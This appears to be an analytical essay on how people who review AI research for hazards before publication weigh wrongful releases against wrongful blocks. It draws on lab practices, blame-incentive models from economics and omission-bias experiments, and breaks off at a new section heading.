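# Asymmetric Blame and the Incentives of Pre-Publication Hazard Reviewers

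## What hazard reviewers decide, and which of their mistakes become visible

Hazard reviewers check, before publication, whether research could help someone cause serious harm. Some AI companies and research organisations run such checks on their papers, code and trained models. Reviewers look for information hazards, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for risks of harm from spreading true information. Unlike ordinary peer reviewers, who try to stop papers that are wrong, hazard reviewers worry most about papers that are right and whose methods work as described.

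A hazard reviewer is anyone whose approval the check requires, whether a scientist, a lawyer, a policy officer or a member of the communications staff. Reviewers can make two kinds of mistake. A wrongful release is approving work whose harm outweighs its benefit, and a wrongful block is stopping, delaying or cutting work whose benefit outweighs its harm. A wrongful release can end up in the newspapers, while a wrongful block usually leaves no trace outside the organisation and often little inside it. A reviewer who knows this will expect more blame for a wrongful release, and that difference is the blame asymmetry.

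### How a paper passes through review

The process normally starts when authors with a draft and a conference deadline need their employer's permission to submit. In 2020 Google fell out with its ethics researcher Timnit Gebru over such a draft. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) reports that Jeff Dean, then the head of Google AI, complained that the authors had given internal reviewers only a day. Dean also wrote that the company wanted its review to match the rigour of a scientific journal. But Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, remembered that reviewers had always checked his submissions for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review.

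Outsiders know even less, because companies rarely publish the details of their internal reviews, as Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) points out. It is often unclear how much, if at all, reviewers consider effects on society, or at what stage.

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has given one of the fuller first-hand accounts of hazard review. *How our principles helped define AlphaFold's release* (Kavukcuoglu, Kohli and colleagues, 2022) describes an Institutional Review Committee that met every two weeks to evaluate projects, papers and collaborations. Its rotating members included machine learning researchers, ethicists, safety experts, engineers, security experts and policy staff. The committee could suggest that a team change or slow a line of research, or consult people outside the company. For AlphaFold, a system that predicts the three-dimensional shape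 of proteins, DeepMind consulted more than 30 outside experts in fields including biosecurity and bioethics. These discussions persuaded the company that AlphaFold would not make it meaningfully easier to do harm with proteins, because so many practical barriers remained. The committee then endorsed a wide release, with papers, open code and a free database. Two years later, *Navigating the Ethical Use and Governance of AI* (Belias, 2024) described the evaluating body as a Responsibility and Safety Council.

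Conjecture, a much smaller company that works on AI alignment, set out its rules in its *Internal Infohazard Policy*. Staff mark every internal project as secret, private or public, and when in doubt they ask the project leader or an appointed "infohazard coordinator". Every project member and the coordinator must agree before a project moves from secret to private. Before anything becomes public, every member must agree and a strong majority of trusted outsiders must approve. One person can therefore block a release but cannot authorize one alone. Any process that requires several approvals works this way to some degree, because each added reviewer is another person who can refuse.

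Besides approving or rejecting a paper, reviewers can ask the authors to cut a passage, approve the paper but restrict the code to people the organisation has vetted, or delay publication. Partnership on AI, whose members come from across the AI field, distinguishes several kinds of delay on its publication-norms project page. An organisation can wait until safeguards exist, until a date announced in advance, or until an outside event, such as another group coming close to the same result. The page also treats the findings, data, model and code as items that an organisation can release or withhold separately. OpenAI combined several of these options with its language model GPT-2. Crootof (2019) recounts in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* that the company published a small version in February 2019 and withheld the training code and key elements of the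 dataset. In May it published a larger version and announced that it would share the two largest with selected partners who were working on countermeasures to misuse.

### Four outcomes and who learns of them

Refusals, delays, cuts and restrictions each keep something from readers, so they can all go under "blocked" when we count mistakes. That leaves four combinations.

| Decision | The work would do more harm than good | The work would do more good than harm |
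|---|---|---|
| Published | Wrongful release. The public may learn of it, if someone misuses the work and others trace the misuse back. | Correct release. Everyone can see the paper; hardly anyone thinks of the reviewer. |
| Blocked | Correct block. The author and perhaps management know of the decision; nobody can confirm that it was right. | Wrongful block. The author may suspect it and management may hear a complaint; the public almost never learns. |

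A wrongful release is the most visible of the four, though some stay hidden. Crootof would have researchers weigh, among other factors, whether the people harmed are likely to learn of the injury and be able to trace it to its source. If a criminal follows a published recipe step by step, investigators may find the recipe, but if a published technique makes a million fraudulent messages slightly more convincing, probably no one will connect the losses to a paper. So a reviewer who worries about blame has much more reason to worry about sudden, traceable harm than about harm that spreads thinly, even where the thinly spread harm is larger in total.

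Reviewers get little credit for correctly approving a release. DeepMind reported in 2022 that people from more than 190 countries had used AlphaFold's database and code, and that it knew of no misuse. The scientists got the praise. A reviewer who correctly blocks a dangerous paper has even less to show for it, because the only evidence of success is that no attack took place.

The author is the person best placed to notice a wrongful block, but is also biased, since most authors think their work deserves to appear. The public tends to hear of a block only when a researcher leaves or complains openly. In *Career Update*, Carlini wrote that getting papers approved at DeepMind had become considerably more difficult than when he joined, to the point where he no longer felt able to do the work he thought most important effectively. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing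 Research* covers a similar dispute, in which OpenAI denied suppressing anything and said it had expanded its economic research. Such complaints show that someone felt blocked, but not whether publication would have done more good than harm.

Cuts are even harder to notice, because the paper is still published. The AlphaFold team first considered leaving out low-confidence predictions, but outside experts persuaded them to include these with clear labels. If the team had left them out, biologists would have received a smaller database and might never have known what was missing. The case is public only because DeepMind chose to write about it. Partnership on AI has suggested requiring authors to report any corporate edits to their papers, but admitted that it did not know how anyone would enforce this.

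Statisticians would call the two mistakes type I and type II errors, but writers on drug regulation disagree about which is which. Some assume that a new drug is unsafe or useless until the evidence shows otherwise, so they call the approval of a bad drug a type I error. Others assume that the drug is good, so they use the same term for the rejection of a good one. A reader who moves between two such articles can take a finding for its reverse. The terms "wrongful release" and "wrongful block" avoid this confusion.

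### Why the data are one-sided

Suppose a reviewer sees 100 papers in a year, approves 90 and refuses 10, and someone later misuses one of the 90. The organisation can calculate a failure rate for the approvals, so far one in 90, but not for the refusals, because its files would look the same whether all ten refused papers were dangerous or none were. Statisticians call this a selective-labels problem, meaning that the decision determines which cases have an outcome to observe. Banks have the same problem with loans, since they never find out whether the applicants they turned away would have repaid.

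The gap matters when managers judge reviewers. Suppose a manager counts only harmful releases. Each refusal lowers the count by one if the paper was harmful and leaves it unchanged if the paper was harmless, so a reviewer who refuses everything gets the best possible score. The manager has no count of wrongful refusals to weigh against that score.

Even an approval is hard to judge by its outcome. Someone who misuses a published method might have found it elsewhere a month later, so Partnership on AI suggests that authors ask how likely another group is to make the same discovery, and how soon. If the danger is rare and severe, years without a disaster are also weak evidence that the approval was right. A release with a 1 in 100 chance of leading to a disaster will turn out fine 99 times in 100, and anyone looking back will be tempted to call the decision sound.

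Evidence about blocked work occasionally appears, when an organisation publishes after a delay or an outsider reproduces what it withheld. Crootof mentions a programmer, Connor Leahy, who rebuilt the largest version of GPT-2 on his own while OpenAI was still withholding it, planned to release his version, and then decided against it. If someone in his position does publish and no harm follows, that is some evidence that the block was unnecessary. It is imperfect because defences may have improved by then and similar tools may be in circulation. It is also available only for work that somebody else is able and willing to reproduce.

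### Three grounds for refusal in one process

Hazard to the public is the only reason for blocking publication discussed so far. Organisations also refuse publication for at least two other reasons: the work might embarrass them, or it might help a competitor. The same people often judge all three in the same process.

*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) recounts an April 2025 Financial Times report that DeepMind had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive generative AI papers. The stated worry was that competitors would benefit, but the new rules reportedly also made it harder to publish work that could expose weaknesses in products, which is a reputational concern. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the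 wider research community. The Information reported that Meta's management put the company's fundamental AI research laboratory under additional review before publication, at a time when it wanted the group to contribute more to products and spend less time sharing research that could help rivals.

A company is entitled to keep trade secrets, and it can withhold a paper without anyone acting in bad faith. But the three grounds for withholding (hazard, commercial value and reputation) can apply to different papers. A study showing that a company's own chatbot gives bad medical advice would embarrass the company, but publishing it would probably make the public safer. A cheaper way to train models may be worth a great deal to rivals and of no special use to criminals. A method for extracting weapons instructions from a competitor's model is a real hazard, but it doesn't harm the reputation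 of the company that found it. If reviewers record only "not approved" for each paper, nobody can later tell which ground decided the matter.

An organisation may overstate a danger to justify a silence that serves its own interests, which Crootof calls the pretext problem. She proposes that organisations be open about what a system can do and why they are withholding the rest, so that outsiders can judge whether the reasons are credible. This works for an announced decision, such as the one on GPT-2, but it cannot work for a paper that nobody outside the organisation knows exists.

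Even honest reviewers can confuse preventing harm with protecting their organisation, and this may be a bigger problem than pretext. Partnership on AI lists a lower likelihood "of causing harm, and associated PR or legal issues" as a single benefit of internal review for organisations. It also asks authors how they would feel if they found their research on the front page of a major newspaper. The question is useful, but it tests for embarrassment at least as much as harm, so a reviewer could answer it sincerely and still protect the organisation rather than the people at risk. The two concerns overlap most when the feared harm is faster AI progress. Staff at Anthropic have said that the company weighs the safety benefit of each release against the risk of speeding up AI capabilities, and has a formal review for difficult cases. A reviewer who keeps a powerful training method secret because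 of that risk also keeps it from competitors, and may not be able to say which consideration weighed more.

### Overblocking and rubber-stamping

Overblocking means blocking more than a fair weighing of harm and benefit would justify. A high refusal rate does not prove overblocking, because a fair-minded reviewer would set a low blocking threshold (the probability of harm above which the reviewer refuses publication) where the possible harm is grave enough. An organisation can also publish later what it withholds now, but it cannot recall what it has published. Crootof grants that this favours withholding, but warns that a strong version of the principle would block useful technology. Reviewers overblock when something other than the balance of harm and benefit, such as fear of blame, pushes the threshold lower still. Delay can also do harm, because authors can lose credit for a discovery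 and a competitor may launch a similar system before anyone has worked out the safeguards.

Rubber-stamping means approving work with little or no real examination. A minor paper may need only a short look, and Partnership on AI recommends a fast route for low-risk work, so speed alone doesn't prove rubber-stamping. Rubber-stamping does harm when people wrongly believe that someone has properly examined the work. Partnership on AI warned in 2021 that badly designed reviews could turn into box-ticking, and that a review that misses something important can give researchers a false sense of security.

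The same reviewer can wrongly block some papers out of timidity and wrongly release others out of carelessness. Suppose the reviewer with 100 papers approved 90 that looked routine, barely opening them, and refused ten that had something alarming in the title. If three of the 100 were hazardous, two among the approved papers and one among the refused, the reviewer made two wrongful releases and nine wrongful blocks. A faultless reviewer would have approved 97 papers, so an approval rate of 90 per cent looks only a little strict, and it doesn't show that the reviewer hardly read most of the submissions.

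Reviewers also face pressure to approve. Researchers need publications, and companies gain standing and sometimes market power from open releases. Crootof expects political and market incentives to favour immediate, concrete benefits over distant, diffuse risks, which would produce too many releases. Does the blame asymmetry push hazard reviewers to block too much, to approve without reading, or to protect their organisation's reputation instead of the public? And how could anyone audit their decisions when no one sees what blocked work would have done?

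## Models of a reviewer who fears blame

Fear of blame can make a reviewer too strict or too lax, depending on which mistakes other people notice. A little algebra shows why, starting with a reviewer who doesn't fear blame and wants only what is best for the public.

### The fair threshold

Suppose a paper has a probability p of being harmful. If it is harmful, publishing it costs the public H. If it is harmless, publishing it brings a benefit B. Refusing it brings neither. The expected cost of publishing is then pH and the expected benefit is (1 − p)B, so a fair reviewer publishes if

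pH < (1 − p)B.

Moving the terms in p to one side gives p(B + H) < B, or p < B/(B + H). The fraction B/(B + H) is the fair blocking threshold.

If a harmless paper brings a benefit of 1 and a harmful one does harm of 20, a fair reviewer's threshold for refusal is a 1/21 chance of harm, or about 4.8 per cent. (These figures, and the figures for blame below, are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.) The reviewer would refuse a paper with a 5 per cent chance of being harmful, even though 19 out of 20 such papers would have done only good. Those 19 authors would have a real grievance, although the reviewer had followed the right rule.

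The rule depends only on the ratio of harm to benefit. If a rival group is about to publish the same result, both H and B shrink, but the threshold moves only if their ratio changes. The formula assumes that the reviewer has two options and a decent estimate of p. In practice, reviewers can also ask for cuts or a delay, and estimating p is usually the hardest part of the job.

### Blame in place of harm

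Now suppose a reviewer cares only about avoiding blame. Let D be the blame this reviewer expects for a wrongful release, meaning the chance that someone notices it times the penalty if they do. Let Q be the same product for a wrongful block. The expected blame is pD for approving a paper and (1 − p)Q for refusing it. The reviewer therefore approves if p < Q/(Q + D), a rule that no longer depends on the harm or benefit to the public.

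Suppose the penalty is 100 for a wrongful release, which might get the reviewer fired, and 10 for a wrongful block, which leads to an unpleasant meeting with a manager. In one organisation, half of all wrongful releases are discovered, but only one in a hundred wrongful blocks is. That makes D = 50 and Q = 0.1, so the threshold is 0.2 per cent. This timid reviewer blocks any paper with more than about a 1 in 500 chance of harm, and so overblocks every paper whose risk is between 0.2 and 4.8 per cent.

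In another organisation the typical harm is diffuse and hard to trace, so only two in a hundred wrongful releases are discovered. Its authors are senior and loud, so the manager hears about nine in ten wrongful blocks. With the same penalties, D = 2 and Q = 9, so the threshold is 82 per cent. This reviewer approves almost automatically, including papers that are more likely than not to be harmful. The two reviewers could be the same person, since only the chances of their mistakes being noticed differ.

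Blame can be asymmetric without distorting the reviewer's decisions. When harm is 20 times as large as benefit, the reviewer's threshold is fair only if D is also 20 times as large as Q. Equal blame for both mistakes would put the threshold at 50 per cent, which is far too lax. The timid reviewer blocks too much because D is 500 times Q, rather than 20 times.

Few people are this selfish. If a reviewer adds the public's stakes to their own, and minds one unit of blame as much as one unit of lost public benefit, their threshold becomes (B + Q)/(B + Q + H + D). This is 1.5 per cent for the timid reviewer and 31 per cent for the obliging one. Both thresholds are closer to the fair 4.8 per cent than they were under pure self-interest, but neither reaches it. How far a real reviewer's threshold would move depends on how they weigh blame against public benefit, which nobody knows. D could also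 be larger than the harm warrants because of omission bias, the tendency to judge harm done by acting more severely than equal harm done by not acting.

### When a careful reading pays

So far the reviewer has known p without doing any work. In practice, learning p requires reading the paper, which takes hours, and the reviewer can decide without reading it.

Let r be the share of submissions that are harmful. A reviewer who approves everything unread expects blame of rD per paper, and one who refuses everything unread expects (1 − r)Q. A reviewer who doesn't read will choose the option with less expected blame. If a careful reading always gives the right answer, it removes that blame, so reading is worthwhile only if the effort it takes is less than the smaller of rD and (1 − r)Q. The table applies this with r at 1 per cent. For the fair reviewer, H and B replace D and Q.

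| Reviewer | Stakes | Blocking threshold | Decision if unread | Highest cost at which reading pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | H = 20, B = 1 | 4.8% | Approve | 0.2 |
| Timid | D = 50, Q = 0.1 | 0.2% | Refuse | 0.099 |
| Obliging | D = 2, Q = 9 | 82% | Approve | 0.02 |
| Blamed heavily for both mistakes | D = 50, Q = 9 | 15% | Approve | 0.5 |

If the burden of a careful reading is 0.15, the public would want every paper read, but neither the timid reviewer nor the obliging one will read any. The timid reviewer will refuse them all, and the obliging one will approve them all. An approval deadline makes this worse if it leaves the reviewer less time, because each hour of reading is then a greater burden.

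More blame makes a reviewer read more carefully only if it falls on the mistake the reviewer makes by not reading. An organisation therefore will not get more careful work from the timid reviewer by punishing wrongful releases more harshly. Doubling D from 50 to 100 leaves the smaller quantity at 0.099, because refusing unread still carries the same expected blame. Louder complaints from authors would likewise not change the obliging reviewer, who already approves everything. The timid reviewer's mistake is the wrongful block, and Q would need to rise only from 0.1 to about 0.5 for reading to be worth as much as it can be with D at 50. Raising Q further would not produce more reading.

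The condition assumes that reading is perfectly accurate, and the timid reviewer behaves worse when it isn't. Suppose the reviewer catches seven in ten harmful papers by reading them and never flags a harmless one. A paper that isn't flagged still has a 0.3 per cent chance of being harmful. That is above the timid reviewer's threshold of 0.2 per cent, so this reviewer refuses the paper whatever the reading shows, and has no reason to read it even if reading takes no effort. If better tools raised the catch rate to nine in ten, the remaining risk would fall to 0.1 per cent and reading could again change the decision.

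Fixed penalties may also understate how much people want to look competent. *On the bad reputation of reputational concerns* (Visser, Swank and Suurmond, 2004) models an agent who can work to find out whether a project is good. Able agents work harder to avoid being mistaken for less able ones, whether or not rejecting the project is a safe choice for the less able. A reviewer with that motive might read papers that go unread in the table, provided the people whose opinion matters can eventually tell informed decisions from lucky ones.

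### Who complains, and about what

D and Q depend on who learns of a mistake and has a reason to mention it. *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (Leaver, 2007) models well-meaning officials who still tend to choose whichever decision keeps an interested party quiet.

Her example is a regulator of electricity prices. The company's costs are equally likely to be low or high, and only the company knows which they are. The regulator can be tough and open a review to cut prices, or be generous and do nothing. The right decision is to be tough when costs are low and generous when they are high. Each regulator gets a private signal about the costs, which is more accurate for more able regulators. Regulators know their own ability and want to make the right decision, but they also want future employers or professional peers to think well of them.

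The company never does worse from a generous decision, whatever its costs. So it announces in advance that it will protest publicly if the regulator is tough when costs are high, and will otherwise stay silent. Observers can then work out whether a tough decision was right, because silence after one means that costs were low, but they learn nothing after a generous decision.

Suppose, for illustration, that half of all regulators are able and are right 90 per cent of the time, while the rest are less able and are right 60 per cent of the time. Suppose also, at first, that everyone acts on their own information. Observers will put the chance that a regulator is able at 60 per cent after a correct tough decision and 20 per cent after a mistaken one, and will leave it at 50 per cent after a generous decision. Able regulators who are tough can therefore expect an average rating of 56 per cent,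 so they welcome the scrutiny. Less able regulators who are tough can expect only 44 per cent, so they have a reason to avoid scrutiny and take the 50 per cent they would get by being generous.

Less able decision-makers don't always avoid tough decisions. If they did, a tough decision would prove that whoever made it was able, and they would be tempted to make one. In equilibrium, they sometimes follow their information and sometimes ignore it and are generous. The more they care about their reputation relative to getting the decision right, the more often they are generous. If they care little enough about reputation, everyone follows their information and the bias disappears.

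The bias also depends on the company exposing some mistakes but not others. Leaver finds no bias if the company never reveals how decisions turned out, because reputation then doesn't affect the choice. The bias need not arise if the company reveals everything either, because a less able regulator then can't hide mistakes by favoring one decision. If the company exposed only misplaced generosity, less able regulators would be too tough instead.

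Hazard reviewers face selective exposure from two groups. Authors, like the company, protest to a reviewer's manager when the reviewer blocks them and say nothing when the reviewer approves something dangerous, often because they don't think it is dangerous. A less able reviewer whose career depends on that manager therefore has a reason to approve. Journalists, security researchers and victims can expose only wrongful releases, so a less able reviewer who worries about them has a reason to refuse. If the analogy holds, scientists who review close colleagues will tend to be lax and communications officers who answer for their employer's press coverage will tend to be strict, even if both want to protect the public.

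The analogy is loose in an important way, because Leaver's company can prove whether the regulator was right once cost data come out at the hearing, while a blocked author cannot prove anything comparable about a paper that nobody has used. A sensible manager will therefore discount the author's complaint. Outsiders can sometimes prove harm, but perhaps only years later, when the reviewer has moved on. Leaver recommends giving a voice to people with opposing interests, for example by subsidising consumer forums. In hazard review this would help only if both sides could support their complaints with evidence and those complaints reached the people who judge the reviewer.

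In *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency*, Prendergast (2003) looks at the same problem from the employer's side. Clients complain when an official wrongly turns them down, but not when an official wrongly favours them, so officials have a reason to give in. Where that temptation is strong, the employer does best to investigate fewer complaints, even though every complaint in this model reveals a real mistake, and to inspect more of the cases that nobody complained about. Decisions also take longer, because officials who fear an investigation want to be surer before they refuse. For a research organisation, this would mean checking more approvals than authors' complaints seem to call for. The argument assumes that an investigation always finds the truth, which is much less plausible for a refused paper than for a denied permit.

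### Two tests of one-sided complaints

Leaver tested her model on US state public utility commissions, which regulate electricity companies. She used the length of commissioners' terms to measure how much reputation mattered to them. A commissioner with a short term will soon need another job and has less time in office to take satisfaction in a good decision, so reputation should weigh more heavily. If Leaver is right, longer terms should lead to more price reviews when companies' costs are falling, because commissioners have less reason to keep the companies quiet. Under the rival theory of capture, in which companies buy favours from officials, longer terms should make reviews rarer, because the two sides have more time to build a corrupt relationship.

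The data covered 99 electricity companies in 39 states from 1982 to 1990. Going from a five-year to a six-year term raised the chance of a review in a given year by 12 percentage points where costs had fallen most, and had no effect where they had risen most. The average effect was about 6 points. An extra year was also associated with household prices that were 0.0666 cents per kilowatt-hour lower. Leaver puts the saving at about $20 per household a year, but a household would have to use about 31,000 kilowatt-hours a year, roughly three times the American average, to save that much.

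A second comparison uses states that shortened their terms, such as Pennsylvania, which went from ten years to five in 1986. Among companies in the five states that changed their terms during the period, the share facing a new review fell from 64 per cent in 1982 to 5 per cent in 1990. In states that kept terms of six years or more, it fell from 57 to 24 per cent. The difference is in the direction Leaver's model predicts, but it is only weakly significant because there are so few states.

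The evidence against capture is stronger than the evidence for fear of criticism. Commissioners with longer terms also have more experience, and might open more reviews because they know how. Leaver's best reply is that reviews dropped abruptly after states shortened terms, when commissioners had less time left but had not yet lost any experience. Most of the records don't show whether the company or the commission requested a review. But if companies had requested the extra reviews, they would presumably have sought higher prices, and prices fell. None of this evidence measures blame directly, and a commissioner's next job is only a proxy for it.

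Actual complaints against police in Los Angeles provide a test. After a scandal over an anti-gang squad, the city's police department decided in 1998 to investigate every complaint against an officer internally. In late 2002 it let commanding officers dismiss complaints they thought frivolous. Prendergast (2021), in *Drive and Wave*, found that arrests per crime fell by 40 per cent between 1998 and 2002, when officers adopted a habit they called "drive and wave". Arrests per crime had returned to their old level by 2006. The county sheriff's department, which did not change its rules, had no such fall and recovery, even at stations surrounded by the city's territory.

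Prendergast attributes much of the response to an imbalance in the 1998 rule, which gave much more weight to suspects' complaints but only slightly more to crime victims'. In his model, suspects' complaints discourage excessive force, but too many of them lead an officer to stop engaging at all unless victims can also hold the officer to account. Some of the lost arrests may not have been worth making. Recorded use of force per crime rose by 35 per cent after the department relaxed the rule, which suggests that the complaints had been limiting the use of force as well as discouraging officers from engaging.

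A police officer can avoid an encounter by driving past, but a hazard reviewer has to return a decision, so the nearest equivalent is to decide without reading. We would expect this from the attention condition when only one kind of mistake brings blame, but we cannot infer from the police data how often it happens in research organisations.

### When managers watch the decisions

Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, shows that a manager's attempt to solve the problem by watching reviewers more closely can backfire. The effect depends on whether the manager observes what an expert decided or how the decision turned out.

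His main example translates easily into hazard review. Suppose half of all papers are harmful and half of all reviewers are good. A good reviewer always recognises a harmful paper but can only guess about a harmless one. A weak reviewer guesses about every paper. Reviewers don't know which kind they are, and they care only about seeming good. A reviewer who privately concludes a paper is harmful has a 3 in 5 chance of being good, compared with 1 in 3 for a reviewer who concludes it is harmless.

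If the manager sees both decisions and outcomes, calling a paper harmful never makes a reviewer look worse than calling it harmless, and sometimes makes them look better. Every reviewer will therefore want to call the paper harmful, whatever they found. Their decisions are then right only half the time, and the manager learns nothing about which reviewers are good. If the manager instead sees only whether each decision turned out right, reviewers do best by following their own findings, and they are right five times in eight.

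This requires one finding to be much stronger evidence of skill than the other. If good reviewers in the example wrongly suspected no more than a quarter of the harmless papers, reviewers would still decide honestly and the manager would benefit from observing their decisions. The pressure can also push a nervous reviewer to approve too many papers, if the organisation admires people who recognise harmless work behind a scary title.

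Prat also finds that observing an expert's decisions is riskier when outcomes seldom come to light, because the fear of being proved wrong keeps the expert from choosing whatever looks good to observers. This risk is high in hazard review, where managers can see every decision but hardly any outcomes. Prat advises keeping decisions secret until people can judge the consequences. But reviewers cannot hide a refusal from the author of the refused work, and most refusals never produce consequences that people could judge.

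*Costly transparency* (Fox and Van Weelden, 2012) shows that better information about outcomes can hurt when one kind of mistake does more damage than the other, because an expert who expects to be checked may choose the option most likely to prove correct. If a paper has a 10 per cent chance of being harmful, a reviewer who wants a good record will approve it and be right nine times in ten. But if the harm would be 20 and the benefit 1, the fair decision is to refuse. Judging reviewers by how many decisions they get right would reward this one for ignoring the size of the harm.

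In Prat's model, the outcome is equally likely to be seen after either decision. *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice* (Lukyanov and Vlasova, 2026) drops that assumption. In its model, an expert recommends either a risky option, whose success or failure the public may see, or a safe one that reveals nothing. For a hazard reviewer, approval is the risky option and refusal the safe one. The expert recommends the risky option only if the private evidence is favourable enough. Among experts of high standing, stronger career concerns raise this threshold, and it rises further as their standing grows, so the most respected reviewers would be the most reluctant to approve. Both results depend on assuming that the reputational return from taking risks falls as an expert's standing rises, which is close to assuming the conclusion.

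Lukyanov and Vlasova do not need that assumption for their proposed remedy, a bonus for risky recommendations that succeed. A large enough bonus can make the expert take risks as often as the employer wants. In the earlier example, the timid reviewer would apply the fair threshold of 4.8 per cent if every approval that proved harmless earned a bonus of 2.4. But when 99 papers in 100 are harmless, approving everything earns the bonus almost every time. If the effort of reading a paper exceeds 0.5, the reviewer switches from refusing every paper unread to approving every paper unread.

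### Authors who anticipate the decision

Most of these models take the submissions a reviewer receives as given, but authors learn what reviewers refuse and choose what to submit accordingly. Carpenter and Ting, in *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, model a company that knows more about its product than the regulator does. It can submit the product, run another experiment or give up. The kinds of mistakes the regulator makes therefore depend partly on which products companies submit. When development is short, companies that can experiment cheaply, usually the larger ones, are more likely to get a bad product approved. The pattern reverses when development is long. American drug approvals gave some support to these predictions.

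In a research organisation, the authors who most fear refusal may never submit, or may choose a different project months earlier. If they hold back hazardous drafts, r falls and the reviewer has even less reason to read the rest. If they hold back harmless work that sounds alarming, the organisation loses it without anyone recording a block. Suppose authors have ideas for 100 papers, drop 30 because they expect trouble and submit 70, of which the reviewer approves 68. The approval rate is 97 per cent, and the 30 abandoned papers do not appear in the reviewer's files.

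## Experiments and surveys on blame and self-protection

How much fear of blame distorts a reviewer's decisions depends on how much blame each mistake brings. Psychologists have studied blame mostly by asking volunteers to judge decisions described in vignettes, which are short invented stories. None of these studies tested hazard reviewers, and a volunteer judging a fictional stranger has much less at stake than a manager whose employer is in the news. But vignettes let researchers change one feature of a decision at a time and see whether the blame changes.

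### Harm done and harm allowed

Spranca, Minsk and Baron published the classic demonstration of omission bias in 1991. In one of their stories, John is about to play Ivan in the final of a tennis tournament. John knows that Ivan is allergic to cayenne pepper and that the club's house dressing contains it. At dinner the night before the match, John either recommends the dressing or says nothing while Ivan orders it. Ivan gets a stomach ache either way. In another story, Ellen sees a car accident caused by Lyle, who lives in her town. She either tells the police that the other driver was at fault or keeps quiet and lets them reach that conclusion themselves.

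The 57 participants in the original study read every version of each story, so they could see what the experimenters were comparing. Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, repeated the experiment online with 313 Americans, registering their predictions in advance and showing each person only one version of each story. When John went on to win the match, participants rated his immorality on a scale from 0 to 100 at an average of 78 if he had recommended the dressing and 64 if he had kept quiet. Across all versions of the tennis story, the effect size was 0.45, meaning the two averages were 0.45 standard deviations apart. At that size, a randomly chosen person who judged the recommendation would be harsher than one who judged the silence a little over six times in ten. Ellen's story gave an effect of 0.47. The effects in the original study were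 1.21 and 1.46, but they are not directly comparable with these because its participants could compare versions side by side.

People hardly excused John's silence, which they still gave 64 out of 100. The gap was much wider when they imagined sitting on a jury and awarding Ivan compensation. The geometric mean, which limits the influence of a few enormous awards, works out at roughly $1,450 if John had recommended the dressing and $200 if he had said nothing. So the size of the bias depends heavily on whether blame is measured as disapproval or as a penalty. If a wrongful release drew a fifth more blame than its harm warranted, a reviewer guided by blame would lower the blocking threshold from the fair 4.8 per cent in the earlier example to 4.0 per cent. If it drew seven times the warranted blame, the threshold would be 0.7 per cent.

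Unlike a hazard reviewer, John and Ellen also want the harm to happen. Participants thought both characters intended the result more when they acted than when they kept quiet, so some of the extra blame may be for a suspected motive. Ellen's choices also differ in that one of them is a lie to the police.

Vaccination is a closer parallel, since parents who decide about it mean well. According to Jamison and colleagues, Ritov and Baron found in 1990 that people would rather risk a child's death from flu than from a vaccine, even when the flu was at least as dangerous. Critics, notably Connolly and Reb, replied that people may hold fixed beliefs about vaccines, and that asking them to trade one probability against another is a poor way to find out what they would choose.

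Baron and Ritov (2004), in *Omission bias, individual differences, and normality*, reviewed this dispute and collected new data. They still found an omission bias, but people differed a good deal, and some showed the opposite, an action bias. They concluded that the bias depends largely on whether someone causes harm directly or indirectly, and less on whether they act. A reviewer who approves a harmful paper causes harm less directly than a doctor who gives a harmful injection, because somebody else has to read the paper and misuse it. A refusal most directly affects the author, who loses a publication. If Baron and Ritov are right, omission bias may be weaker in hazard review than in medicine, and concern for the author may even lead reviewers to favor approval.

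People can also think worse of inaction when they know nothing about the result. *Are actions better than inactions?* (Sunderrajan and Albarracín, 2021) reports four preregistered experiments on deliberately dull behaviour, such as flipping or not flipping a switch. Participants rated the actions more favourably, mainly because they assumed actions had better results, and in the last experiment they also preferred to act themselves. An organisation may therefore think well of a reviewer who is busy approving papers or demanding changes, until something goes wrong.

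### When publishing is the default

Approving and refusing are both things a hazard reviewer does, so it isn't obvious which counts as the action. The tennis story offers a clue. In one version, John recommends the house dressing before Ivan has chosen. In another, Ivan has already ordered the safe Italian dressing and John talks him out of it. Compared with silence, the effect on judged immorality was 0.30 for the early recommendation and 0.60 for changing Ivan's mind. People may blame someone more for changing a course that was already set. They may also simply have been surer that John made the difference, because Ivan had already made a safe choice.

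Baron and Ritov also found a small bias in favour of whatever is usual, but it was too weak to account for omission bias. A refusal needs an explanation in an organisation that publishes nearly everything, as does a release in a secretive one, because each is unusual there.

Suppose one organisation publishes every paper after ten days unless a reviewer objects. Blocking a paper is then the conspicuous act, and a reviewer who misses a hazardous one has only failed to stop it. Another organisation publishes nothing without a reviewer's signature, much as Conjecture requires its staff to agree before a project becomes public. There, signing is the conspicuous act, and refusing just leaves the paper unpublished. The same person might be lax under the first rule and strict under the second. This is an inference from the experiments, none of which compared the two rules.

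However, I doubt that changing the paperwork would shift all the blame. Stopping dangerous papers is a hazard reviewer's job, so people may judge a reviewer who misses a hazard as they would judge a lifeguard who watched someone drown. Publication also changes the status quo whichever rule applies, because the paper was not public before.

Tetlock and Boettger (1994), in *Accountability amplifies the status quo effect when change creates victims*, asked participants to judge, much as a gatekeeper would, whether a drug was acceptable for the American market. They varied the drug's risks and benefits, whether it was already on sale, and whether participants felt accountable for their judgment. Participants were especially unwilling to accept risk when the drug was not yet on sale and when they felt accountable. Accountable participants facing a new drug of moderate or high risk were also especially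 likely to put off the decision or pass it to someone else, even though the drug would have saved many more people than it killed.

The participants also thought about the problem in more complex ways, so they weren't being lazy. Tetlock and Boettger don't say the participants were simply wrong, since a choice that looks irrational in one ethical framework can look reasonable in another. Someone who believes that a regulator must above all not cause deaths will refuse a drug that someone who weighs lives saved against lives lost would approve. An unpublished paper resembles a drug not yet on sale, and a hazard reviewer can also delay or ask for one more opinion. But most papers have no victims as easy to picture as patients with side effects.

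### Judging a decision by its result

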